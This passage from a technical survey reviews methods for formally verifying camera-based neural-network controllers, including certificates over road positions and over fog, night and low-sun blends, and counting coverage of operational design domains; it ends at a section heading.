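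The safe cells include every offset on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and probably has no time to turn. In a second analysis, Katz and colleagues started from all offsets within 10 m and all headings within 10 degrees, which is 30% of the modelled rectangle. They proved that within 16 seconds the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre and stays there.

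The proof lets the latent variables take any allowed value at every step, so it also covers drives in which the dashes jump around in ways they never would on a real runway. This makes the result stronger than necessary and harder to prove. Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described joining such a generator to the controller as the state of the art.

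A generator can also vary a single photograph. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, train generators so that moving along one direction of the latent space changes one property gradually, such as the amount of rain. All versions of a photograph from dry to wet then form a line segment, which is a much easier input set for a verifier than a region with many dimensions. For a steering network and 500 dashcam images, they certified an unchanged decision on 97.5% of the images under light rain and 70.9% under heavy rain. For fog the shares were 96.2% and 61.7%. Some of the failures may come from loose bounds. Each certificate covers one line through one photograph, so these percentages resemble certified accuracy more than a share of a domain. Yuan and colleagues had no correct rainy versions to compare with, so their numerical checks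 of the generators cover only geometric changes such as rotation. They also point out that the method cannot certify a change that the generator never saw in training. (A more direct approach to weather blends pairs of simulator frames.)

### The gap between modelled and recorded images

Yang and Rinard did not compare their scene with photographs. In every tile, the 512 sky pixels must be exactly black. Suppose a real camera faced the same black sky and its noise had a standard deviation of one brightness step. Each sky pixel would be recorded as zero with a probability of about 69%, and all 512 would be with a probability of about 10⁻⁸². Practically no recorded image would lie in any of the 960,000 boxes, although the boxes cover 100% of the positions. Widening every pixel range by a few brightness steps would let most of these images in, but would also loosen the error bounds.

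A learned generator has the same problem. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so they use a verifier to find the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They define recall as the share of training images for which this distance is within a chosen limit.

Of their two candidate generators, the one trained to copy the larger generator's pictures had mostly smaller distances. The other, trained directly against the discriminator, drew almost only views between the dashes, so its nearest matches lacked large pieces of the centre line. The better generator's worst match is near the edge of the state space and shows an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. It would probably help to train the generator on a wider range of positions than the proof needs, as Yang and Rinard did with their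 position network.

Katz and colleagues measured recall on the generator's training images, so recall for new images may be lower. They also narrowed the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed pictures near the limits, and this leaves out 36% of the latent square. Recall barely changed, so the excluded pictures probably matter little for the training images. The proof also does not bound the steering angle for images at the distances they measured from the nearest generated picture. At a distance of 1, an image may differ from that picture by 22 brightness steps in each of the 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated variation and pixel noise to future work.

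Serrano and colleagues used a weaker check. They measured the structural similarity between the simulator images and the decoder's versions, and got 0.823 on an index that equals 1 for identical images. This figure summarizes the training images, so it doesn't show how bad the worst image is or whether the differences affect the distance estimate. They also argue that the decoder draws correct views for angles between those in the training set, and count this as an advantage over testing. They could have tested this claim by rendering the same views in the simulator.

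In principle, a bound on the distance between recorded and generated images can extend the error bound to recorded images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof limits the error to 25 cm on generated images, and that every recorded image lies within a distance of 1 of the generated image for the same state. If a verifier shows that the network's estimate can change by at most 10 cm over that distance, the error on recorded images is at most 35 cm, because both images share the same true position. This amounts to certifying a tube around the generated images instead of the images alone.

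The distance has to be measured. If 1,000 independent held-out images all lie within a distance of 1, the next image from the same source lies farther away with a probability of at most 1 in 1,001. At 30 frames a second, that would still allow about one such frame every half minute. In video, these frames would come in runs, which is worse for steering. Neither Serrano and colleagues nor Katz and colleagues combine a measured distance with a proof in this way. Both also take their images from simulators, so the difference between the simulator and a real camera has to be accounted for as well.

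### Bounding the perception error without a map

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) argues that it makes no sense to prove anything about how a state becomes an image, because engineers don't know all the factors involved, such as light and road surface, or how these affect the pixels.

Their example is a lane-keeping system in a simulator, whose lane-detection network takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. They replace the camera and the network together with a simple rule that gives, for each state, a set of possible estimates of the car's offset and heading. A linear formula fitted to simulated data determines the centre of each set, and they look for the largest set for which a program checker can still prove that the car stays in its lane.

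The proof therefore holds for every modelled state and involves no pixels. How well the sets match the real network's estimates still has to be measured. Hsieh and colleagues report a match of over 90% under some conditions, with finer sets and a narrower range of environments, but poor agreement in other parts of the state space. Even if each estimate had an independent 90% chance of falling inside its set, 20 successive estimates would all do so only 12% of the time.

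*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives error bounds that hold with a stated probability. It splits the state space into regions, because a camera network may be accurate in one place and poor in another. For each region, it records the largest error on each of many simulated drives and uses a high percentile of these as the bound. The permitted failure probabilities of all regions add up to 5%, so with a probability of at least 95% every error on a new drive stays within the bound for its region. A reachability program then computes all states the vehicle can get to under those errors. The paper tests the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to swing its way up a hill, using a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images.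 With seven regions, the computed sets had a total width of 4.36 and the analysis took 256 hours, compared with 5.51 and 48 hours for the best method that varies its bounds by time instead of position. On 2,000 held-out drives, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time. The guarantee needs no model of the camera, but it applies only to whole drives with the same starting conditions, controller and blur, and it allows up to 5% of drives to leave the computed sets.

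## Certifying a continuous range of fog, darkness or low sun

Proofs over ranges of road position either hold the light and weather fixed or let a generator's latent variables control them. A proof can instead fix the camera's position and cover a continuous range of a single scene property, such as the amount of fog. The verifier then has one unknown number per position instead of thousands of unknown pixel values.

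### Changes that follow a formula

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, applied this idea to changes that a formula describes exactly, such as brightness and contrast. A pixel with value x becomes

x′ = min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1)

where b shifts the brightness, c scales the contrast, and the min and max keep the result between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.05, a pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.49. Ordinary neurons can compute this formula, so Mohapatra and colleagues put it in front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network has only two inputs, b and c, and a standard verifier can bound its output over a range of both.

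The cruder method finds how far each pixel value could change and certifies the whole box of possible values. That box also contains pictures in which some pixels brighten while their neighbours darken. For one network that reads German traffic signs, the verifier could certify an average lightness change of only 0.0025 this way, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Adding the extra layer raised the average to 0.134, and cutting the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A search for failures found the first failure at 0.365 on average, so the certified range extended about nine tenths of the way to the nearest known failure.

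Mohapatra and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why some ranges must be cut into many pieces. Their verifiers replace the network with linear bounds. If one set of bounds proves that a group of images gets the right label, it proves the same for every weighted average of those images. Averaging a traffic sign over many angles gives a smeared overlay that may look like a different sign, so these verifiers cannot certify a wide range of angles in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues split rotation into half-degree steps with 100 smaller pieces in each, and certified rotations of up to 31.5 degrees on average for the traffic signs.

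A later program, described in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022), uses the results on previous pieces to predict how large the next piece can be. With a limit of 90 minutes, it proved 96% of the largest certifiable ranges of brightness, contrast and colour in an average of 29 minutes, while existing ways of splitting proved 73% in 58 minutes.

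Work on camera movement is much further behind. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, produced the first certificates for it by changing the classifier. Theirs draws 1,000 views of an object from randomly shifted camera positions, averages the network's outputs over them, and returns the class with the highest average. A small movement of the camera barely changes the mix of views, so the answer stays the same for any shift along one axis smaller than

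(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the spread of the random shifts, p₁ is a lower bound on the average for the winning class, p₂ is an upper bound on the average for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 10 cm, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 12.8 cm. In a simulated room with 20 objects, 81.7% of the test views were certified for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object.

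These certificates are statistical, with 99% confidence, and hold only for the averaged classifier. They also need a dense three-dimensional scan of the room, which the program uses to draw the shifted views. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) needs fewer views, reaching about 80% with 30% of them. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) replaces the statistical guarantee with a proof. The competition benchmark with camera movements of about 0.01 mm uses the same room, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The statistical certificates allow about 10,000 times as much movement.

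Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, still call robustness to camera movement an open problem. They derive exact formulas for how the image of a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a road marking, changes when the camera moves, provided nothing blocks the view. On the competition's traffic-sign networks, they tried six kinds of movement, with ranges of 5 degrees or 1 m, and certified none of the test images. However, 178 of the checks ran out of time, so the networks may be robust in some of those cases. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, and that was not trained for robustness, they certified 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

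Weather is harder to put into a formula than brightness or camera angle. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) verifies traffic-sign classifiers against haze, blur and contrast, and notes that such changes are usually too large for pixel balls to cover. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that simple equations often cannot describe changes in weather and uses neural networks instead, so the guarantee depends on how well those networks model the changes. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) draws a straight line from a clean picture of a digit to a fogged copy and treats each point on the line as a different amount of fog, which avoids modelling the weather.

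### Blending two simulator frames

Ghalan and colleagues use the same kind of line for steering. At each position p on a route in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they capture one frame in clear conditions and one with the weather or light changed. The images they certify are the blends of the two:

xₚ(s) = clear frame + s × (changed frame − clear frame), with s between 0 and 1

If a pixel on a lane marking has the value 0.80 in clear air and 0.55 in fog, it has the value 0.70 at s = 0.4. All the blends for one position lie on a straight line in pixel space, and so do their weighted averages, so the theorem about averages is not an obstacle here.

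They apply this to fog, night and low sun. Low sun has a larger effect than one might expect, because at that angle the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow. At night the simulator turns on the headlights, which brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

The two roads are a highway loop, driven in both directions, and a 2.3 km lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one steering network on clear conditions only and another on all four conditions. All have three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 neurons that can switch on or off, and the arterial ones have 50,944 and 101,888. Each learned to copy a larger network that drove well but was too large to verify easily. Ghalan and colleagues found that adding layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times looser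 than widening the existing layers to the same number of neurons.

At each position, the verifier cuts the range of s into 16 pieces, bounds the steering command on each piece and keeps the worst bound. In principle it could find the exact worst value, because these networks are piecewise linear. Along a line segment, the steering command changes slope at finitely many points, and its largest and smallest values occur at one of those points or at an end of the segment.

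### The steering test

The verifier compares the network's steering command on a blend with its command on the clear frame, so the certificate limits how far fog can move the steering but does not establish that the steering was right in clear air. The limit is the tolerance of 0.0120 from the lane-keeping example, which depends on T, the assumed duration of a steering error. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T (1.85 s) on the highway and used the same value on the arterial. They report that no highway verdict changes over a 1.7-fold range of T, which corresponds to a 2.9-fold range of the tolerance.

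The tolerance calculation assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane with the full 0.668 m of clearance. On the arterial, however, both networks strayed about 0.4 m from the centre even in clear conditions, so much of that clearance could already be gone when the fog begins.

They average the deviation over all positions on the route and certify the network if no choice of strengths can push that average past the tolerance. They use an average because a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. But an average over a whole route can also hide errors that last. The tolerance is derived from an error that persists for 1.85 s, during which the car covers 16.5 m, while the arterial average covers 133 positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deviation is ten times the tolerance at ten neighbouring positions and zero at the rest. The average is then 0.75 of the tolerance,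 so the network is certified, although the car would leave the lane after about 0.6 s of such steering. An average over two or three positions would match the derivation of the tolerance better, but it might also reject networks that drive cleanly, as the test on the single worst frame did.

### Results on the two roads

The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre in simulation (the limit is 0.668 m) and the verification outcome. Each drive is three laps with the condition at full strength.

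| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m, certified* | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all four | 0.12 m, certified* | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m, certified* | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
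| Arterial, all four | 0.40 m, certified* | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

Ghalan and colleagues point out that the four certificates marked with an asterisk are vacuous. In the clear case the verifier compares the clear frame with itself, so the deviation is zero for any network, however badly it steers.

The certification results match the drives in ten of the twelve remaining cases. In five of those the network got a certificate and kept its lane, and in the other five it got no certificate and left its lane. All six highway cases match, but Ghalan and colleagues chose the test and fitted T on that road, so the arterial is the fairer trial. Four of the six arterial cases match, and in the other two the network kept its lane but got no certificate. No network left its lane in a condition it was certified for.

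Certification is a poor indicator of the margin, though. The arterial network trained on all four conditions was certified in low sun even though it strayed 0.67 m, the entire clearance, but it was not certified at night, when it strayed only 0.30 m.

The arterial network's result may also be partly luck. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks on all four conditions for that road, using two widths and eight random seeds, and drove them for 83 laps against a stricter limit. None passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. After ruling out network size and image resolution, they attribute the difficulty to the road. This raises the question of how a domain description should account for road type.

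### Failures at intermediate strength

On the arterial, the network trained only on clear conditions has its worst steering somewhere between the clear frame and full strength:

| Condition | Deviation at full strength | Worst strength s | Deviation there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 of the tolerance | 0.41 | 1.01 of the tolerance |
| Low sun | 0.37 of the tolerance | 0.60 | 1.87 of the tolerance |

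A check only at full strength would have passed both cases. Ghalan and colleagues therefore argue that one has to bound the whole range. Their argument is sound for the averaged deviation, which need not be largest at full strength.

They also say that the intermediate peaks explain why this network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But those laps took place at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, so a peak at s = 0.41 cannot have caused the failures. More likely, the route average missed something, such as an error on one bend or the different views the camera records once the car has begun to drift. Similarly, on the highway in low sun, the clear-trained network left its lane although its average deviation stayed within the tolerance at every strength. So in three of the five failed drives, the test would have predicted success at the strength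 the car met.

Nobody has yet run drives at the intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues leave that to future work. The fog result is also marginal, because a T of 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s would bring the deviation of 1.01 within the tolerance. The low-sun deviation is large enough to stay outside the tolerance under such adjustments.

### The claim of 10¹³³ combinations

The two cases drove cleanly but were not certified because the verifier allows a different strength at every position, so fog may be dense at one point, absent 14 m later and then dense again. For the arterial network trained on all four conditions, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns like this that push the average to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and, in the opposite direction, to 1.210 times at night. These are concrete counterexamples, so a better verifier would not have certified the cases either. When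 the researchers searched for the worst single strength along the whole route, both cases stayed within the tolerance.

With the same freedom, ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, which they call impossible to drive or sample. They acknowledge that no single drive can present most of these combinations, because the simulator applies one setting to the whole road. Real fog comes in patches, but it is unlikely to form the exact pattern that pushes the steering the same way at every position.

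The number also overstates the difficulty of the calculation. The deviation at a position depends only on the strength at that position, so

largest average over all combinations = average over positions of the largest deviation at each

The verifier therefore never has to check combinations of strengths. It bounds the network's deviation on 133 × 16 = 2,128 short line segments, which takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. A tester can use the same shortcut by running the network on ten strengths at each of the 133 positions, which makes 1,330 images. Averaging the largest deviation at each position gives the exact worst case among all 10¹³³ combinations. The proof adds only the strengths between those ten, a much smaller gain than the exponent suggests.

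A proof that assumes the same strength at every position would be closer to actual driving conditions, and the same bounds nearly provide it. One would average the bounds over all positions for each of the 16 pieces, then take the worst average. The strength could still vary within a sixteenth of the range, and the proof might certify the two networks that drove cleanly.

### Why a blend is not thinner fog

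The certificate covers every blend between the two frames, but a driver would want it to cover every density of fog. The two differ because fog hides distant things more than near ones. In the usual model, named after Koschmieder, the share of an object's own light that reaches the camera from a distance d is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog, and the rest of what the camera sees is the colour of the fog. A blend of strength s keeps a share of

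(1 − s) + s · e^(−βd)

Take full fog with β = 0.05 per metre and look at two lane markings, one 20 m away and the other 80 m away. Then choose the thinner fog that matches the half-strength blend at 20 m, which has β = 0.019:

| Distance | Full fog | Blend with s = 0.5 | Thinner fog, β = 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 37% | 68% | 68% |
| 80 m | 2% | 51% | 22% |

At 80 m, the blend shows more than twice as much of the marking as real fog of the matching density would. No other density matches the blend at both 20 m and 80 m, since one that matches at 80 m leaves 84% of the marking visible at 20 m. In a half-strength blend, half of the clear picture remains at any distance, so the network may be relying on distant markings that thinner fog would hide. The mismatch is smaller when the full fog is light. With β = 0.005, 84% of the marking is visible at 80 m in the blend and 82% in the matching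 thinner fog.

When a low sun rises slightly, the edge of the terrain's shadow moves, so part of the road may be in full sunlight and part in full shadow. The blend instead gives the whole road a fainter shadow, so the failure at s = 0.60 may not correspond to any position of the sun.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried the analytic fog model because its density has a physical meaning. Fitted to the simulator's fog, it explained 84.8% of the variation in road-area pixels (R² = 0.848). But the network reacted far more strongly to the modelled fog than to the simulator's, and analytic models of night failed in the same way. The researchers also considered real photographs from the ACDC dataset, which pairs pictures taken in bad conditions with clear-weather views of the same places. The paired pictures come from separate drives, though, so the differences between them include changes in viewpoint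 and scene.

Their choice makes sense at the end of the line, where the image is exactly what the simulated car sees. But the intermediate images have no physical meaning, whereas the analytic model reproduces the progression from thin to dense fog correctly but not the network's response to it. One could reduce the problem by rendering several densities and blending only between neighbouring ones, so that every blend stays close to a rendered frame. All of this concerns the simulator's fog and doesn't show how the networks would react to real fog.

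### The part of the domain that these certificates cover

Each certificate covers every strength s from 0 to 1, but only at the positions where the verifier ran, which are every eighth control step. The car moves at 8.94 m/s and steers every 0.2 s, so these positions are 8 × 0.2 × 8.94 ≈ 14.3 m apart. The certificates do not cover the road between them, so seven of every eight images the network steers from are outside the certified set, even if the car repeats exactly the same lap.

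Blending cannot fill these gaps, because a blend of two frames taken 14.3 m apart would show two faint sets of lane markings. Covering the road between the positions would require a model of how the image changes as the car moves, like the one Yang and Rinard used to tile road positions, with fog strength as an added parameter. The same applies to the views a drifting car would have from other sideways positions and headings.

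Ghalan and colleagues excluded the arterial's two intersections, where an expert controller drove, from every measurement. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time, which a line between two frames cannot represent. Their measurements also omit combinations such as fog at night. A foggy night would need its own rendered frame, and because the strengths of fog and darkness would vary together, dividing each into 16 pieces would make 256 pieces per position.

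The speed is fixed at 20 mph (32 km/h), even on the highway. The tolerance shrinks as speed rises, so a network whose bound is half the tolerance at that speed would no longer be certified above about 45 km/h if T stays the same.

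## Counting the certified cells of an operational design domain

Ghalan and colleagues tested lane-keeping networks on two roads under four conditions, for eight combinations in total. A real operational design domain (ODD) also varies in road layout, traffic, road surface and speed. To state what share of the ODD the proofs cover, engineers have to divide it into cells, each a combination of attribute values, and decide when a cell counts as covered. In most published figures, a cell counts as soon as one test or recording falls inside it.

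### From attributes to cells

The count starts with a list of the domain's attributes. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, provides a taxonomy of attributes for road vehicles. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-readable format, ASAM OpenODD, whose definitions align with that standard. The format sorts attributes into scenery (road types and infrastructure), environment (weather and light) and dynamic objects (vehicles and pedestrians). A guide by AVSC, an industry group for automated vehicles, divides attributes more finely, with separate headings for road surface, movable roadside objects and connectivity.

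The next step is to cut each attribute into values. An invented motorway domain might look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Five values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Lanes per direction | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or more |
| Scenery | Bend radius | straight, over 1,000 m, 500–1,000 m, 250–500 m, under 250 m |
| Scenery | Lane markings | fresh, worn, interrupted, doubled, hidden |
| Scenery | Road surface | dry, damp, wet, standing water, snow |
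| Environment | Precipitation | none, drizzle, heavy rain, hail, snowfall |
| Environment | Visibility | over 1,000 m, 500–1,000 m, 200–500 m, 50–200 m, under 50 m |
| Environment | Light | day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Dynamic objects | Gap to the vehicle ahead | no vehicle, over 100 m, 50–100 m, 20–50 m, under 20 m |
| Dynamic objects | Vehicle in the next lane | none, ahead, alongside, behind, cutting in |
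| Dynamic objects | Own speed | five bands up to 130 km/h |

Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. The count depends on how finely the engineers divide each attribute. With ten values per attribute there would be 10¹⁰ cells, about a thousand times as many, and the same tests would cover a correspondingly smaller share of the same roads.

Some cells describe situations that cannot occur, and these should not count against the tests. A rule that the road cannot be dry in heavy rain removes 390,625 cells, or 4%. But such rules need care, since a bridge can keep the road beneath it dry. A wrong rule deletes real situations from the domain and raises the coverage figure.

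### Counting pairs of values

Testing all 9.8 million cells is infeasible because people have to make the images partly by hand. A common alternative is to require only that every pair of values of different attributes occur together in at least one test case. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test case sets a value for all ten attributes and therefore covers 45 of them.

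Covering every pair of values for any two of the ten attributes takes at least 25 cases, and 45 are enough. If the five values are numbered 0 to 4, the first 25 cases correspond to the 25 choices of two numbers a and b. In each case, six attributes take the values a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, modulo 5. Any two of these six attributes take all 25 combinations of values. The other four attributes copy the first four, so the only missing pairs are those in which an attribute and its copy differ. Another 20 cases cover these pairs.

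These 45 cases cover all of the pairs, 0.0005% of the cells and at most 36% of the 15,000 combinations of three values. Pairwise coverage is useful if failures mostly require no more than two unusual conditions at once. A network that fails only when fog, low sun and worn markings occur together could pass all 45 tests.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, generalise this to groups of k attributes and let experts demand more images for important values. Each value has a weight, and the number of images required for a combination is normally the product of its weights. If rain and bends both have weight 3, the data set needs nine images of rainy bends. The measure is

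k-projection coverage = Σ min(images found, images required) / Σ images required

Both sums run over every group of k attributes and every possible combination of their values. The minimum prevents extra pictures of a sunny straight road from making up for a missing picture of a rainy bend.

Their worked example has six data points and three attributes with three values each. Three of the points have the values (2, 0, 2), two have (1, 1, 1) and one has (0, 2, 0). The result depends heavily on k and on the weights:

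| Attributes taken together | All weights 1 | All weights 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 9/9 = 100% | 15/18 = 83% |
| k = 2 | 9/27 = 33% | 18/108 = 17% |
| k = 3 (full combinations) | 3/27 = 11% | 6/216 = 3% |

So the same six images support a claim of 100% coverage and a claim of 3%.

Projection also makes the coverage easier to compute. When experts add rules about impossible combinations, full coverage requires counting every combination that the rules allow, which is a very hard problem in general. Projection coverage requires only a check, for each small group of values, of whether at least one allowed case contains it. Twenty attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (For triples, the paper prints 10,260, but its own formula gives 30,780.)

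To fill the gaps, an algorithm adds one case at a time. For k = 1, it picks a value that still lacks images for every attribute that has one, combines these values into one case and repeats, which gives the smallest possible set of additions. For larger k, Cheng and colleagues use an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can only be 0 or 1. Each value of each attribute has a variable, and exactly one variable per attribute must be 1. Each combination that still lacks images also has a variable, which can be 1 only if the new case contains all of the combination's values. The solver maximises the number of these combinations in the new case, an image generator draws the case, and the procedure repeats until no combination lacks images. Because the program chooses the best case at each step rather than the best set overall, the finished set may be larger than necessary. For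 k = 3, they prove that finding even the best single addition is computationally hard.

The test used a detector for vehicles ahead and described the driving domain by six attributes: weather, lane curvature, number of lanes, current lane, a vehicle in front and an oncoming vehicle. One rule excludes driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72 full combinations of attribute values. Starting from five images, the program added six and covered 100% of the pairs of values. The eleven images cover at most about 15% of the full combinations.

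Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing scenarios with this kind of coverage, then measuring robustness within each one with formal verification. Their coverage figure counts images, so it would be the same if the detector missed every vehicle. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that test results from such selections are invalid unless one also knows how often each combination occurs.

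### Cells filled by recorded traffic

Engineers can extract test cases from recordings of real traffic instead of generating them. They then need to check whether the recorded scenarios cover the ODD and whether the extraction missed anything in the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from a project on type approval, proposes one measure for the first check and three for the second.

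The measure for the ODD uses scenario categories, such as "a vehicle cuts in", and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". The tags should follow from the ODD description, and they recommend the tags in ISO 34504 for a domain written according to ISO 34503. If N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios of category C that carry tag L, then

tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

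where n is the number of scenarios required for each tag and category. They computed all four measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories.

| Measure | What it counts | Result on HighD |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | combinations of tag and category with at least n scenarios | 100% for n = 10 |
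| Time | moments that belong to at least one scenario | about 75% |
| Vehicles | nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario | 100% only for vehicles within 10 m ahead in the same lane |
| Vehicles over time | the share of their time nearby during which they do so | the same or slightly lower |

The first measure has 180 cells, one for each combination of 18 tags and ten categories. The cell with the fewest scenarios has 12, in which the automated car changes lanes with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while another vehicle moves right. Coverage is therefore complete up to n = 12, and is about 97% at n = 100, based on the published counts.

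The 100% figure covers only 18 tags, all of which describe the type, position, speed or manoeuvres of other vehicles. None concerns weather, light, road surface or bends, so a recording made entirely on dry, straight roads at noon could reach 100%. The measure also pairs each tag with a category and never checks two tags together.

The choice of categories can easily change the time measure. In the uncovered 25% of moments, no vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. Two categories such as "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" would also cover every moment, but they would describe almost nothing. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that a faulty extraction program can raise coverage by detecting scenarios that never happened.

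### Using physics to remove cells

Aviation regulators ask for something stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence that the tests of a machine-learning component leave no gaps in its ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, interpret this as requiring at least one data point in every relevant cell, with all parameters combined. Their method reduces the number of cells before testing coverage:

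1. Group related parameters, for example the type and the intensity of precipitation, provided that the grouping hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Establish which parameters depend on one another, and whether a physical law or only a statistical pattern links them.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Cut each parameter into ranges, with narrower ranges where the parameter has more influence on safety.
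5. Check which remaining cells contain a data point, and list the rest.

They demonstrated the method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five parameters describe an encounter: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. These were too few to need grouping, so they skipped the first step. They also treated all values as equally critical, so they divided each parameter into ranges of equal width.

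| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| All five quantities | 55,296,000 |
| Other aircraft in level flight, previous advice ignored | 192,000 |
| After removing cells by physical reasoning | 76,416 |
| Cells that contain at least one data point | 2,001 |

The third row rests on two rules. The first asks whether the aircraft can still get close enough to collide. Only one of them changes altitude, by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second, and a near collision means a vertical separation below 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the encounter matters only if the relative altitude is at most

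h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

The limit is 633 feet with ten seconds left and 1,500 feet, the edge of the domain, with about 26 seconds left. The second rule removes every encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which halves the number of cells. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the rest. Together, the two rules remove 60.2% of the cells.

The data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. Their 1.97 million rows reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). After the reduction, coverage fell to 2,001 of 76,416 cells (2.62%), because the reduction removed more than two thirds of the occupied cells. The program lists the 74,415 cells still uncovered, so engineers can turn each one into a new simulation and repeat the check until none is left.

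This gap was measured, unlike the one in the agricultural study by Felske and colleagues. They write that a first set of scenarios leaves more than half of the parameter space unverified, but they are describing a schematic drawing that they call a metaphor.

A reduction much larger than 60%, from 55 million to 192,000 cells, came from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. Ignoring the previous advice may be reasonable, since it mainly keeps the system from changing its advice too often. But other aircraft do climb and descend, and the table of parameters allows rates of up to 3,200 feet per minute. The simulations could have reached at most about 0.1% of all 55 million cells.

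Stefani and colleagues say the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. The altitude limit supports this claim because it is based on the fastest possible approach. The second rule is harder to defend because it excludes every separating encounter. A wrong climb command from VerticalCAS could turn two separating aircraft towards each other, and tests that follow this rule cannot find that error.

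### What would change on a road

The method would need several changes for a lane-keeping function. First, it would need a separate way to handle the many road attributes that have no natural order, such as the condition of lane markings or the type of a junction. The method divides only quantities that are continuous or can be placed on a scale, such as time of day expressed as brightness.

Physical laws would also remove fewer cells. A car taking a bend with a radius of 50 m at 130 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of 26 m/s², far more than road tyres can provide. That combination should still be counted, because a car can arrive at the bend at 130 km/h, and the approach is when it most needs to brake. Most links between road attributes are statistical. For example, strong wind and dense fog seldom occur together, but they can. Stefani and colleagues allow removing very unlikely combinations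 only if the certification authority agrees.

Much of the reduction in the number of cells would have to come from grouping, which the aircraft study never tried. In the invented motorway domain, replacing the 25 combinations of precipitation and road surface with eight sensible ones would cut the number of cells from 9.8 million to 3.1 million. That helps, but it still leaves far too many cells to test one by one.

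VerticalCAS and a lane-keeping network differ most in their inputs. VerticalCAS receives the quantities that define the cells, so a verifier could take a whole cell as its input set, as the competition programs do for the related ACAS Xu networks. A lane-keeping network receives an image, and a cell such as "worn markings, drizzle, dusk" contains an endless variety of images. Counting such cells requires a clear definition of when one is covered.

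### Three ways to count a cell as covered

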